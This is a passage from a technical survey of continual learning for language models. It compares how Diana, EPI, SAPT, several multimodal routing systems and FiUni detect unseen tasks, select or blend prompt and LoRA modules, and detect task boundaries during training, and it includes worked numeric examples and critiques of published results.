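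More seen tasks may make the problem worse. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection*, found that F1 on unknown intents fell for every method they tested as the share of known intents grew. They attribute this to overlap in meaning between known and unknown requests, but the changing share of unknown inputs probably explains some of it, as in the 2020 experiments.

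### Seen inputs outside their radius

The opposite error sends an input from a seen task to the fallback prompt. Diana's keys routed 75.35% of seen inputs correctly when they had no option to reject, and 68.81% with the radii. The detector therefore sent about 6.5% of seen inputs to the fallback prompt when they would otherwise have received the right one. The seen-task results imply a gap of 8 to 11 points between right and wrong prompts, so these errors lower the seen-task average by between half a point and three quarters of a point. With the fixed radius of 0.35, the share of seen inputs that lost the right prompt was 10.5%.

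A single sphere per task makes this error hard to avoid, because a task's inputs rarely form a ball. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification*, argue that a ball small enough to exclude unknown requests also excludes many known ones. They replace it with an ellipsoid, which can be longer in some directions than others. Xu and colleagues instead split each intent into two clusters, and set each cluster's radius to the mean distance of its examples plus a multiple of their standard deviation. This beat the previous best F1 on unknown intents in all their settings, by 0.85 to 17.12 points, with an encoder of only 22 million parameters that they didn't train further. Neither group tested whole tasks, but a dataset such as SQuAD is much more varied than an intent and has more to gain from several clusters.

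### Formats without a fallback prompt

Diana has a fallback prompt for each format it trained on but no rule for inputs in other formats. Such an input would have to be assigned to one of the existing formats, whose prompt will have learned the wrong kind of answer. Dai and colleagues didn't measure this. All six of their unseen tasks share a format with a seen task, so "unseen" in their results means a new dataset in a familiar format. MNLI and CNN/DM come closest to a real change of format, and Diana's absolute scores are least favourable on these two, with MNLI not far above chance and a CNN/DM summarization score of 15.80.

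### Radii that never met an unseen input

The boundary loss uses only a task's own examples, so the radius depends on how widely those examples are spread, not on where other tasks begin. A compact task gets a small radius even if no other task is nearby, and a varied one gets a large radius that may cover its neighbours. Dai and colleagues compared the learned radii only with the fixed 0.35. They didn't try scaling the radii up or down, as Zhang and colleagues did for intents, so they didn't measure whether the radii are the right size for whole tasks.

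Diana uses its stored examples of other tasks to place the keys but not to set the radii. In *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023) argue that an ordinary out-of-distribution detector is a poor choice for predicting the task in continual learning because it ignores such examples. Their own method uses the replay data and what the model has learned about its tasks.

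Zou and colleagues create examples of unknown requests by mixing the vectors of known requests with different labels. If a mixture lands inside or close to a boundary, the loss pulls the boundary in. But a mixture can only lie between known classes, usually close to one of them, so it provides little information about a task that lies elsewhere.

A language model can also handle the requests a classifier is unsure of. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025), the classifier passes these requests to a language model with a short list of likely intents, and the model either picks one or answers that the request is out of scope. The model learns to give the out-of-scope answer without any out-of-scope training data, from known requests paired with lists that omit the right intent. This trains it to notice when a known intent is missing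 from the list, which is easier than recognising a request unlike anything in the training data.

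## EPI and SAPT: choosing one learned module, or mixing them all

Diana tests whether an input belongs to any seen task before giving it a task prompt. EPI and SAPT also work without task names, but neither has such a test. EPI always uses the stored module whose task looks nearest to the input, while SAPT always uses a weighted mixture of all its modules. Both freeze the backbone and freeze each module once its task is over, so any remaining forgetting comes from how they select modules.

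### How EPI guesses the task

*Rehearsal-free Continual Language Learning via Efficient Parameter Isolation* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents EPI, a text classification method built on BERT-base, which has about 110 million parameters. For each task, EPI trains an output layer for the task's class labels and a prefix, which is like a soft prompt but adds vectors inside every attention layer. A prefix has two sets of 16 vectors in each of 12 layers, 294,912 numbers in total. That is 0.27% of BERT-base's parameters, so about 370 prefixes take up as much storage as another copy of the model.

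To guess the task, EPI runs the text through BERT without a prefix and averages the output vectors into a single vector $h$. It has stored the mean vector $\mu$ of every class it has learned, and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how inputs spread around their class means across all tasks. It then computes the Mahalanobis distance from $h$ to each mean:

$$d^2(h,\mu) = (h-\mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h-\mu)$$

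EPI takes the prefix of the task with the nearest class mean and runs the text through BERT again with that prefix.

The covariance matrix makes a difference count for less in directions where all inputs vary a lot. Suppose $h$ is (0, 0) and the variance is 4 in the first direction and 0.25 in the second. A class mean at (3, 0) then has $d^2$ = 9/4 = 2.25, and a class mean at (0, 1) has $d^2$ = 1/0.25 = 4. The ordinary distance would favour the second mean, but EPI picks the first. Wang and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance identified the task more often than the ordinary distance on all three collections they tried. They also tried running every prefix and keeping the most confident answer, but this worked poorly because a classifier can be very confident about a text from a task it never learned.

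EPI's lookup has two advantages over Diana's. It stores one centre for each class instead of one key for each task, and the centres are plain averages that need no training.

On five collections of news, reviews, encyclopedia articles and questions, EPI averaged 77.3. LAMOL, which replays generated examples and was given the task identity, averaged 76.5. On a smaller version of the same data, EPI scored 74.43, L2P 29.86 and joint training 75.40. Much of EPI's score comes from the frozen backbone. When Wang and colleagues dropped the prefixes and gave each text the label of its nearest class mean, the method still scored 69.78 on the smaller version.

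### What a wrong guess costs

Web of Science, a set of scientific abstracts split into seven related tasks, is harder to route. EPI chose the right prefix for 85.78% of the texts and classified 77.84% correctly. A wrong prefix always leads to a wrong label in this class-incremental test, so EPI must have correctly labeled about 91% of the texts it routed correctly.

The routing formula would then predict a gain of 13 points from perfect routing, but the real gain seems to be about 5. In *Rehearsal-free Modular and Compositional Continual Learning for Language Models*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2024) trained a separate module for each task, told the system which one to use, and got 82.78. If the two experiments are comparable, only about a third of the misrouted texts would have been classified correctly with the right prefix, so texts that are hard to route are also hard to classify.

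The same paper has EPI's results on other data and larger models:

| Data and backbone | Separate modules, task given | EPI, task guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Web of Science, BERT | 82.78 | 77.83 |
| Sentiment in 12 African languages, AfroXLMR | 52.41 | 43.10 |
| Five text collections, BERT | 79.0 | 77.3 |
| Five text collections, few examples, T5 | 75.1 | 56.4 |
| Five text collections, few examples, Llama 2 7B | 76.6 | 48.4 |

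Guessing the task lowered the score by less than 2 points on the five collections with BERT but by 28 with Llama 2. Model size alone doesn't explain this, because EPI did much better with Llama 2 in the SAPT experiments, scoring 72.27 with the 7-billion-parameter version on a sequence of fifteen classification tasks. EPI may have done better there because every input began with a written instruction that nearly identified its task, such as a request to judge a review from an e-commerce platform.

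### How SAPT mixes its modules

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind PCLL, objected to both parts of this design in *SAPT*. Modules trained in isolation can't build on earlier ones, and a selector that works separately from training has to learn again which module suits which input. SAPT therefore uses the same calculation for training and selection.

The modules are either soft prompts of ten vectors or LoRA modules, and each has a key $k_i$. SAPT turns the input's token vectors into a query $q$ with a small trained network, and then computes

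$$a_i = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot k_j/T}}, \qquad \theta = \sum_i a_i\,\theta_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ stands for the parameters of module $i$, $a_i$ is the module's weight, and $T$ is a constant. A larger $T$ makes the weights more even. The weights are positive and add up to 1.

Suppose the query is (2, 1), $T$ is 1, and there are three modules with two parameters each (all numbers invented):

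| | Key | $q \cdot k_i$ | Weight | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.67 | (4, 0) |
| Module 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 2) |
| Module 3 | (−0.5, 1) | 0 | 0.09 | (−2, 2) |
| Blend | | | 1 | (2.48, 0.67) |

A system that kept only the best match would use (4, 0).

While SAPT learns task 3, the gradient changes module 3, its key and the network that produces the query. As in CODA-Prompt, the weighted sum lets the loss on the answers train the key. But all tasks share the query network, so training on a later task changes the queries of older inputs. If the query in the example drifts to (1, 1), the weights become 0.38, 0.38 and 0.23, and the input gets a different mix although no stored module has changed. A new module can also take weight from the old ones. A fourth module with a score of 2 would cut module 1's weight from 0.67 to 0.40. *CART* (2026), a paper on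 models that read both images and text, likewise notes that preserving old LoRA modules doesn't guarantee they stay effective.

SAPT corrects the drift with generated examples. For each task, it trains a module to generate inputs like that task's, without answers. It also stores the task's average weights right after learning it. During later training, SAPT feeds the generated inputs to the query network and adds a Kullback–Leibler penalty when the resulting weights move away from the stored ones. LFPT5 and PCLL use generated examples to retrain the model on old tasks' answers, whereas SAPT uses them only to keep the selection stable. According to the paper, the stored averages come from each task's test inputs, but a system in real use would have to compute them from training inputs.

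The stored weights are zero for every module that was added later, so the penalty also stops old tasks from using newer modules. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that learning new tasks does not improve performance on old ones.

### SAPT on seen tasks

Zhao and colleagues used two benchmarks of fifteen tasks each. SuperNI has three tasks of each of five types: dialogue, information extraction, question answering, summarisation and sentiment analysis. Long Sequence has fifteen classification tasks and comes from the Progressive Prompts paper. These are the results with T5-Large, which has 770 million parameters, averaged over two task orders:

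| Method | SuperNI: average | Forgetting | Long Sequence: average | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One LoRA module, trained in sequence | 6.43 | 33.39 | 9.72 | 78.61 |
| Progressive Prompts | 3.34 | 35.57 | 7.98 | 71.55 |
| L2P | 12.73 | 11.87 | 57.98 | 22.49 |
| O-LoRA, which adds up all modules equally | 25.89 | 26.37 | 69.24 | 7.00 |
| LFPT5 | 34.37 | 15.80 | 67.01 | 13.89 |
| Replay of real examples | 35.37 | 16.92 | 71.28 | 13.05 |
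| EPI | – | – | 75.15 | 1.61 |
| SAPT with prompts | 41.11 | 1.32 | 79.14 | 1.68 |
| SAPT with LoRA | 51.54 | 0.91 | 82.02 | 1.50 |

EPI has no SuperNI score because its statistics need class labels, which a summarisation task doesn't have. Progressive Prompts scored close to 80 on Long Sequence when it was given the task identity. Here it didn't have the task identity, and every input got all fifteen prompts. It shows heavy forgetting although none of its prompts changed after training.

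SAPT with LoRA also forgot little on larger models. With the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, its forgetting on the two benchmarks was between 1 and 3 points, and its average score on SuperNI rose to 56.95 with the 13-billion-parameter version. The T5 tests included models of up to 11 billion parameters.

The penalty against drift is essential to SAPT. Without it, SAPT's average fell to 11.12 on SuperNI and 10.18 on Long Sequence, about the same as a single LoRA module trained on the tasks in sequence. Replacing the penalty with ordinary replay gave 45.41 and 76.93.

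Another ablation comes closest to comparing a blend with a hard choice. Zhao and colleagues trained each module on its own task alone and had a separate selector pick the single most likely one. The averages were 44.36 and 67.81, which are 7 and 14 points below the complete system. But this version removed both the use of earlier modules during training and the blend at test time. A third version, which kept the blend in training and learned the selector afterwards, scored 45.90 and 77.61. So on SuperNI most of the loss came from separating selection from training, and training the modules in isolation and picking only one lowered the average by just 1.5 more points.

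### SAPT on fifteen unseen tasks

Zhao and colleagues then tested the finished T5-Large models on fifteen more SuperNI tasks that none of them had trained on, again three of each type:

| Type of unseen task | Untrained T5 | O-LoRA | LFPT5 | SAPT with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 7.49 | 4.39 | 6.96 | 11.56 |
| Information extraction | 6.70 | 9.89 | 35.32 | 29.66 |
| Question answering | 4.28 | 25.38 | 35.00 | 38.04 |
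| Summarisation | 12.14 | 8.26 | 13.26 | 13.77 |
| Sentiment analysis | 4.54 | 50.41 | 21.51 | 50.62 |
| **Average** | 7.03 | 19.67 | 22.41 | 28.73 |

SAPT had the best average, which Zhao and colleagues credit to its ability to combine what it has learned. But nearly all of its 6-point lead over LFPT5 comes from sentiment analysis, where O-LoRA did just as well by adding up all its modules without any attention. On information extraction, LFPT5 did better even though it has no modules to choose from and keeps training one prompt on tasks of the same type. Much of the large gain over untrained T5 probably comes from practice in following written instructions, which all three trained systems had.

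The comparison also lacks the two rows that would be most informative about blending, SAPT restricted to its single best module and a jointly trained model, and it can't include EPI. The table is therefore good evidence that a system with blended modules can be useful on unseen tasks, but weak evidence that the blending is the reason.

"Unseen" has a narrow meaning here, as it did for Diana, because each new task belongs to a type with three seen tasks. One of the question-answering tasks, QA-ZRE, was also among Diana's unseen tasks, though the two experiments use different models and scores. AmbigQA may differ most from the training tasks, because the model has to write the questions even though the benchmark classes it as question answering.

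### One module or a blend for an unfamiliar input

EPI's classifier can't answer a question from an unseen task with new labels, because the module it chooses can only output the labels of the task it was trained on. A model that generates its answers as text could still use EPI's rule for choosing a module, so EPI's rule and SAPT's mixing can be compared on such a model.

If the three modules from the worked example are changes to a model's weights, (0, 0) leaves the model unchanged. If the best change for an unseen task is (2, 1), half of module 1 plus half of module 2 gives exactly that, while the nearest single module is 2.2 away. This is the favourable case for mixing, where the new task shares parts with old ones. For example, a system that has learned to summarise news and to follow dialogues might summarise dialogues this way.

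Now suppose the best change is (0, −3). All three modules have a second number of zero or more, and so does any blend whose weights are positive and add up to 1. The best blend is about 4.1 away from this target. The untouched model is only 3 away, so using no module would be better, but neither EPI nor SAPT allows that.

Even in the favourable case, the selector has to find the right weights for an input unlike any it trained on. SAPT's weights don't show whether an input is unfamiliar, because they add up to 1 however badly it matches the keys. *The Geometry Is the Memory* (2026), which routes images to LoRA modules, contains a similar warning. Its routing score omits a term that is the same for every task. This doesn't change how tasks rank for one image, but it generally makes the score unreliable for ranking different images by novelty.

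EPI is better placed here because it could compare an input's distance to the nearest class mean with a limit, as Diana does with its radii, but EPI sets no such limit. An input beyond the limit could go to the frozen backbone without a prefix, if that backbone can write an answer. Wang, Liu and colleagues drew on research into detecting unfamiliar inputs when they designed EPI's way of guessing the task.

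### Two more ways to blend

MoCL (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2024) also adds up all its modules, but weights each one by the cosine similarity between the input's vector and a trained vector for that module's task. The weights don't have to add up to 1, so if the input's vector is at right angles to every task vector, all the weights are zero and the model uses only the backbone. That would be a kind of fallback, though the paper tests only seen tasks.

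Without task names, MoCL did about as well as EPI. It scored 1.4 points higher on Web of Science, 2.5 higher on the African languages and 0.4 higher on the five collections with T5, but 3.2 lower on the five collections with BERT. Blending did not solve the selection problem, since MoCL scored 90.59 on Web of Science when given the task name and 79.23 without it.

*Latent-LoRA* (Rahimi Azghan, Gudur and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Much like EPI, it stores several centres per task and a shared covariance matrix, and uses them to compute the probability of each task. It then blends the modules, using these probabilities as weights. The selector has no trained parameters, so it can't drift and needs no generated examples. On models of up to 13 billion parameters, forgetting on SuperNI was 0.01. The paper doesn't compare the system with SAPT, whose published averages for T5-Large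 on the same four sequences are 0.7 to 3.7 points higher.

In practice, this blend often puts nearly all its weight on one module. On SuperNI, the system gave the right task a probability of nearly 1 for almost every input. One task can also get nearly all the weight when the input fits none of them. A task's probability is proportional to $e^{-d^2/2}$, where $d$ is the input's distance from the task, so if an unfamiliar input has hypothetical squared distances of 3,000 and 3,010 to two tasks, the nearer task still gets a weight of 99.3%. Rahimi Azghan and colleagues expect trouble when seen tasks overlap, such as two sentiment tasks that differ only in subject. Their main experiments don't include unseen tasks.

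*CaLLM* (Celik, Vettoruzzo and Vanschoren, 2026) returns to choosing a single LoRA module by the nearest stored average. During training, data beyond a distance limit get a new module. The ordinary test mode ignores this limit and always uses the nearest module. A second mode, for data that arrive in small mixed batches, comes closer to a fallback. If a batch is far enough from everything to need a new module, the system uses the frozen backbone to answer it before training starts. The scores for those batches count toward a running average over the whole stream.

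### Routing in models that read images and text

Since 2025, much of the work on choosing among modules has used multimodal models, which take an image and a written instruction. Routing in these models can look almost solved. Hu and Zhou (2026), in *Dynamic Cross-Modal Prompt Generation for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning*, trained one prompt generator per task for a 7-billion-parameter model and chose the generator whose task average was nearest to the input. On CoIN, a benchmark of eight tasks, this scored 67.48, compared with 68.17 for perfect routing and 57.65 for always using the last task's generator.

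Yi, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Routing Saturation* that such benchmarks are too easy. One system matched 99.76% of inputs to the right module on a benchmark of six tasks. Another matched over 80% correctly on 17 of 24 tasks while ignoring the images. Matching was easy because the benchmarks had few tasks and the instructions identified each one through fixed phrases, such as a field labelled "Reference OCR token:". Yi and colleagues built a benchmark of 34 tasks with more uniform wording, and the share of correct matches fell in eight of nine comparisons. Better selectors then raised that share by up to 16.3 points and the final score by up to 4.6 points.

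Their criticism probably applies to text benchmarks too. Each SuperNI input includes a written instruction for its task, so the near-perfect selection in the *Latent-LoRA* experiments may partly reflect the instructions' wording.

Yi and colleagues also treat hard and soft selection as versions of one method, controlled by a single constant. They multiply each module's similarity score by this constant, 28 in their own baseline, before turning the scores into weights. At 28, two modules with similarities of 0.80 and 0.75 get weights of 80% and 20%. If the similarities are 0.80 and 0.60, the first module gets 99.6%. A very large constant in effect selects a single module. They test only the 34 tasks of the training sequence, so their results don't show which constant suits an unseen task.

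The nearest thing to an unseen-task test in this group comes from Mohta, Ak and colleagues (2025), in *Routing-Based Continual Learning for Multimodal Large Language Models*. Their system trains a LoRA module for each task and then a vector that recognises the task's typical activations. At test time each token goes to the best-matching module, so different parts of one answer can use different modules. They added the modules one by one to a 2-billion-parameter model and scored all the tasks at each stage, including those without a module yet:

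| Modules available | Hateful memes (accuracy) | Film genres (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 | 46.6 |
| Image captions, visual entailment | 61.9 | 48.3 |
| The same plus hateful memes | 71.6 | 45.3 |
| The same plus film genres | 71.2 | 63.2 |

Before a task had its own module, the other modules changed its score by less than 2 points, and in one case lowered it. Adding the task's own module then raised the score by 10 points for memes and 18 for film genres.

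A bad choice can do more damage. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 54.2 on film genres with no module and 47.8 with the module for image captions. But the system stayed within a point of the untrained model, at both sizes, on three general tests of reasoning, charts and documents that were not in the training sequence. Sequential fine-tuning lowered the smaller model's scores on these tests by 12 to 18 points.

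Mohta and colleagues found a clearer gain on MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages. Their system had two modules, one trained on maths in text and the other on maths with images. In English, the share of correct answers was 0.57 with no module, 0.62 with the image module, 0.78 with the text module and 0.82 with routing between the two. In Chinese, routing scored 0.64 and the text module 0.62. MGSM has 250 problems per language, so routing beat the text module by about ten problems in English and five in Chinese. These conditions favour mixing, because the new task shares its main skill, maths, with the tasks the modules were trained on.

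## FiUni: deciding during training whether a new task has begun

EPI and SAPT identify the task at test time but still rely on marked task boundaries during training. In task-free continual learning, training examples arrive in one stream without task labels, and the system has to detect when the task changes, for example from film reviews to medical questions.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning*, present FiUni, a system for this setting. It trains LoRA modules instead of prompts, but its central decision resembles Diana's. It compares new data with stored tasks and uses thresholds to decide whether to reuse old knowledge or start afresh.

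### Noticing a change without a label

An early approach, *Task-Free Continual Learning* (Aljundi, Kelchtermans and Tuytelaars, 2018), monitors the mean and variance of the training loss over a sliding window. When both fall below set limits, it takes this plateau as a sign that the model has settled and updates its estimates of which weights matter, which it uses in a penalty like that of elastic weight consolidation. It looks for another plateau only after a peak, when the mean loss rises above the last plateau's mean plus one standard deviation.

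This signal is flawed because the loss measures how difficult the data is for the model, not whether it comes from a new task. The loss may barely change when a new task is easy, and a run of hard examples from the old task can raise it. Titsias, Sygnowski and Chen (2020) used saved earlier versions of the model to predict new data and applied statistical tests to the predictions, with a bound on the false alarm rate.

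There may also be no single right way to divide a stream into tasks. Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, argue that a stream has no built-in tasks, just as the same behaviour can reasonably be described as moving about, running or extending a leg. Any method for finding boundaries needs a criterion from the experimenter, and different criteria put the boundaries in different places. FiUni's criterion is whether two batches of data make the pre-trained model sensitive to changes in the same directions.

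### The main directions of a batch

Elastic weight consolidation uses Fisher information to measure how much the network's output would change if a weight changed slightly (van de Ven, 2025, *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*). Han and colleagues apply the same idea to directions, which are combinations of weights that change together.

The full Fisher matrix has a row and a column for every weight. For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, that would be 1.1 trillion entries. FiUni therefore uses an approximation called K-FAC. For one example, the gradient of the layer's weights is the product of two vectors, the activation $x$ that enters the layer and the error signal $\delta$ that comes back to its output during training. K-FAC stores one average for each:

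$$\mathcal{A} = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top], \qquad \mathcal{G} = \mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top]$$

Together these matrices have 2.1 million entries. FiUni keeps only the top few eigenvectors of each matrix, the directions along which the batch's activations and error signals are strongest. It compares four directions per matrix on T5-large and eight on Llama-3.1-8B, in a single layer near the end of the model.

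FiUni computes this summary with the original pre-trained model rather than the one being trained, so a batch's summary stays the same however many tasks the system has learned. The queries in L2P and Diana are stable in the same way. Computing the summary requires an extra forward and backward pass.

Before FiUni, *Task2Vec* (2019) used the Fisher information of a fixed image network to describe each task as a vector. According to *Fishers for Free?* (2025), such vectors also help predict which language task is good preparation for another.

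### The overlap formula in two dimensions

Suppose a batch has two inputs, which reach the layer as (2, 1) and (1, 2). Then

$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\begin{bmatrix}4&2\\2&1\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}1&2\\2&4\end{bmatrix}\right) = \begin{bmatrix}2.5&2\\2&2.5\end{bmatrix}$$

The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, 4.5, is (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the two inputs. The other eigenvalue is only 0.5, so FiUni would keep the first direction and drop the second.

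For two batches $i$ and $j$ with $r$ activation directions each, the overlap is

$$s_V = \frac{1}{r}\,\lVert V_i^\top V_j\rVert_F^2$$

This is the sum of the squared dot products between every direction of one batch and every direction of the other, divided by $r$. It is 1 when the two sets span the same space and 0 when they are at right angles. FiUni computes $s_U$ in the same way for the error signals and averages the two scores.

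With one direction per batch, the overlap is a single squared dot product. In this invented example, the stored task has the direction (1, 0) on both sides, and the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.7, as in the T5-large experiments:

| Batch | Activation direction | Error direction | Two overlaps | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.96, 0.28) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.92, 0.64 | 0.78 | Reuse |
| B | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.50, 0.64 | 0.57 | Extend |
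| C | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) | 0.36, 0 | 0.18 | Create |

Real layers have far more dimensions. In a layer with 768, two random sets of eight directions would overlap by about 0.01. A score of 0.5 therefore means that two batches have a lot in common, though it may still be low for two texts that pass through the same language model.

### Reuse, extend or create

FiUni adds a module for each task it has discovered to the frozen weights $W_0$:

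$$W = W_0 + \sum_k U_k R_k V_k^\top$$

$U_k$ and $V_k$ hold the main directions of the batch that started module $k$, and they stay frozen. Only the small matrix $R_k$ between them trains. For each new batch, FiUni finds the stored module with the highest overlap score, and then

- at or above the high threshold, it continues to train that module's $R_k$,
- between the thresholds, it extends that module with a few new directions, after removing the part that the old ones already cover,
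- below the low threshold, it creates a new module from the batch's own directions.

FiUni reuses or creates a module only if two consecutive batches meet the same condition. If each batch from a familiar task independently had a 5% chance of falling below the low threshold, two in a row would do so 0.25% of the time. After creating or extending a module, FiUni also waits a set number of steps before it can do either again.

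The thresholds are fixed numbers, unlike Diana's learned radii. The high threshold is 0.7 in all the main experiments, and the low threshold is 0.5 for T5-large and 0.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. Han and colleagues don't describe how they chose these values. Their illustration on T5-base, a smaller model, uses 0.65 and 0.85.

### How well the score recognises a task

Han and colleagues first checked that the score reflects similarity between tasks. Using T5-base, they compared the sequence of fifteen text classification tasks from the Progressive Prompts experiments, with 32 examples from each task. Scores were mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the same task or related tasks, and mostly below 0.6 for unrelated tasks. Three tasks about whether one sentence follows from another had high scores with each other. The closest pair of sentiment tasks was Yelp and Amazon, which both involve predicting a star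 rating.

Two separate samples from the same task usually matched better than samples from different tasks. But the score ranges for same and related tasks overlap, so a score of 0.8 could mean that an old task continues or that a similar one has begun.

Han and colleagues show FiUni's decisions along the stream but report no accuracy for task detection. FiUni created new modules when the data changed from a sentence-inference task (CB) to one about word meanings (WiC), and again when it changed to one about causes and effects (COPA). It extended the old module when one sentence-inference task followed another, and reused the Yelp module for Amazon reviews. It also created modules at some changes that hardly affected the loss, such as Amazon reviews to Yahoo questions. A detector based on loss peaks might have missed these changes, but the paper doesn't include one for comparison.

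They argue that FiUni tracks "latent tasks", phases of training that need similar learning and needn't match the datasets. This definition is reasonable, and Korte and colleagues' argument supports it, but it means almost none of FiUni's decisions could count as a mistake. For example, if FiUni extends a module in the middle of one dataset, they can explain this as variation within the task.

Research on images shows that the detection of task changes can be scored. The method in *LargeMonitor* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a frozen encoder to compare each batch of images with recent ones, and added up the drops in similarity until the total crossed a limit. A detection counted as correct if it fell close enough to the true change. Encoders with 21 million parameters could find abrupt changes of class without error. When the surroundings changed but the objects stayed the same, only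 an encoder with 6.7 billion parameters made no errors.

### Results on three sequences

Han and colleagues tested FiUni on four text classification tasks, the fifteen tasks above and the eight varied tasks of TRACE. In the first two sequences, a batch at a task boundary could mix two datasets. On TRACE, each batch came from a single task because the tasks needed different batch sizes.

The table gives average performance. O-LoRA adds a LoRA module for each task and keeps the modules' directions at right angles to one another. SpaRTA combines shared and task-specific modules. The method in *ELLA* (2026) penalises overlap between a new module and the sum of the old ones. All three methods must be given the task boundaries during training. The T5-large scores for ELLA come from its own paper because Han and colleagues left them out.

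| Method | Told the boundaries | T5-large: 4 tasks | 15 tasks | TRACE | Llama-3.1-8B: 4 tasks | 15 tasks | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One LoRA module, trained in sequence | No | 39.3 | 4.2 | 12.1 | 74.9 | 65.9 | 28.2 |
| O-LoRA | Yes | 72.0 | 67.9 | 23.1 | 69.5 | 66.8 | 28.5 |
| SpaRTA | Yes | 72.7 | 70.0 | 16.7 | 75.8 | 71.7 | 31.3 |
| ELLA | Yes | 79.9 | 73.6 | 40.0 | 77.6 | 74.2 | 33.3 |
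| FiUni | No | 75.0 | 68.3 | 32.9 | 77.9 | 76.0 | 55.2 |

On Llama, FiUni has the best score in every column, although its lead over ELLA on four tasks is only 0.3 points. On T5-large it trails ELLA by 5 to 7 points. Han and colleagues suggest that T5-large's narrower layers run out of room for new directions over a long stream of tasks.

FiUni's 22-point lead on TRACE is due more to weak baselines than to FiUni itself. Chen and colleagues scored 50.8 with the same model by sequentially fine-tuning all the weights, which is not far below FiUni's 55.2, though the two experiments aren't directly comparable. The baseline scores on Llama also match those in *ELLA* to the second decimal, so Han and colleagues probably copied them.

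The baselines on T5-large are just as uncertain. Sincari, Gheorghe and Barbalau (2026), in *Muon Can Outperform Dedicated Continual Learning Methods*, reran the four-task sequence over five random seeds and three task orders. O-LoRA scored 81.0, 9 points more than in Han and colleagues' table. Adding a new LoRA module for each task, with no protection against forgetting, scored 75.8, compared with the published 63.6. FiUni's 75.0 is about equal to that rerun score. Changing the task order alone moved a method's average by up to 6 points.

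*Unlocking Continual Learning Abilities in Language Models* (2024) presents MIGU, a competing method that needs no task boundaries and updates only the weights that produce the largest outputs. Full fine-tuning of T5-large with MIGU scored 78.8 on the four tasks and 73.8 on the fifteen. Han and colleagues list only MIGU combined with O-LoRA, at 71.6 and 65.3. The MIGU paper reports 76.6 and 70.0 for that combination, and *ELLA* reports 71.6 and 65.3 for O-LoRA alone, so Han and colleagues' row appears to be mislabelled.

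### Fewer trained parameters

On the fifteen tasks, FiUni trained 3.62 million parameters on T5-large, compared with 35.39 million for O-LoRA. Han and colleagues attribute the reduction to both the small matrix $R_k$ and the sharing of modules between tasks, but sharing seems to have contributed little. Each module has 32 × 32 trainable parameters in each of T5-large's 288 attention matrices, or 294,912 in all, so fifteen separate modules would have needed only 4.42 million. The actual total matches twelve modules and one extension.

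The count also leaves out the frozen directions, which FiUni must keep to train a module again later. Each module's frozen directions contain 18.9 million numbers and take up eight times as much storage as an O-LoRA module.

### What the ablations leave open

The ablations vary only how FiUni computes the similarity score. Using too few directions or examples made same-task and cross-task scores harder to tell apart, while the choice of layers and modules had little effect.

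No ablation measures how the decisions affect final performance. The most useful one would run FiUni with the true boundaries and a separate module for each dataset, to show how much detection helps or hurts. Han and colleagues also didn't vary the thresholds or remove the option to extend. On the four-task sequence with T5-large, their settings list zero added directions per extension, so FiUni's extensions apparently added no capacity.

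The FiUni paper doesn't report forgetting either, on the grounds that the usual measures need task boundaries. The system isn't given the boundaries, but the experimenters know them and could have filled in the score matrix. Forgetting is a real possibility because FiUni trains a module further when it reuses it, which EPI and SAPT never do.

### A batch in training and a single input at test time

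FiUni and Diana both compare a distance or overlap with a threshold, but FiUni's decision is easier. It uses 32 examples with their correct answers, can wait for a second batch before acting, and can train on the data whichever way it decides. Creating an unnecessary module wastes some parameters. Diana must choose a prompt from a single input without the correct answer and respond immediately, so if it chooses the wrong prompt, the user receives the answer produced with that prompt.

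FiUni's score can't be used unchanged at test time because its error signal $\delta$ depends on the correct answer, which a test input doesn't have. Van de Ven describes a version of the Fisher information that samples answers from the model's own predictions, which could be used instead. The activation directions can be computed without an answer. Han and colleagues propose their detector for selecting modules in other systems, but they don't test it on single inputs.

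At test time, FiUni passes every input through the sum of all its modules, so an input from an unseen task gets everything the system has learned, relevant or not. There is no fallback and no unseen-task score. Tests in *ELLA* show that summing modules can harm other abilities. After training on the four classification tasks, O-LoRA, which also sums its modules, scored below the original Llama-3.1-8B on four of five general tests, by up to 8 points. ELLA matched or beat the original model on all five.

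The experiments also leave out two situations that a real stream would include. Each dataset appears only once, so they don't test whether FiUni can recognise an old task that returns after a long gap, where comparing each batch with every stored module should help most. The switch from one dataset to the next is also abrupt, with at most one mixed batch at each boundary, so it is unclear what FiUni would do if one task gradually gave way to another.

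## Routed Continual Learning: written memories chosen by a language model

FiUni and the systems before it store what they learn as trained parameters, in soft prompts, LoRA modules or the backbone itself. This requires access to the model's internals, but companies offer many of the strongest models only through a text interface. With such a model, a continual learning system can write down what it learns and add that text to the model's input later. The model's weights never change, so a new task can't overwrite what they hold about an old one.

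### Learning a class as a three-sentence summary

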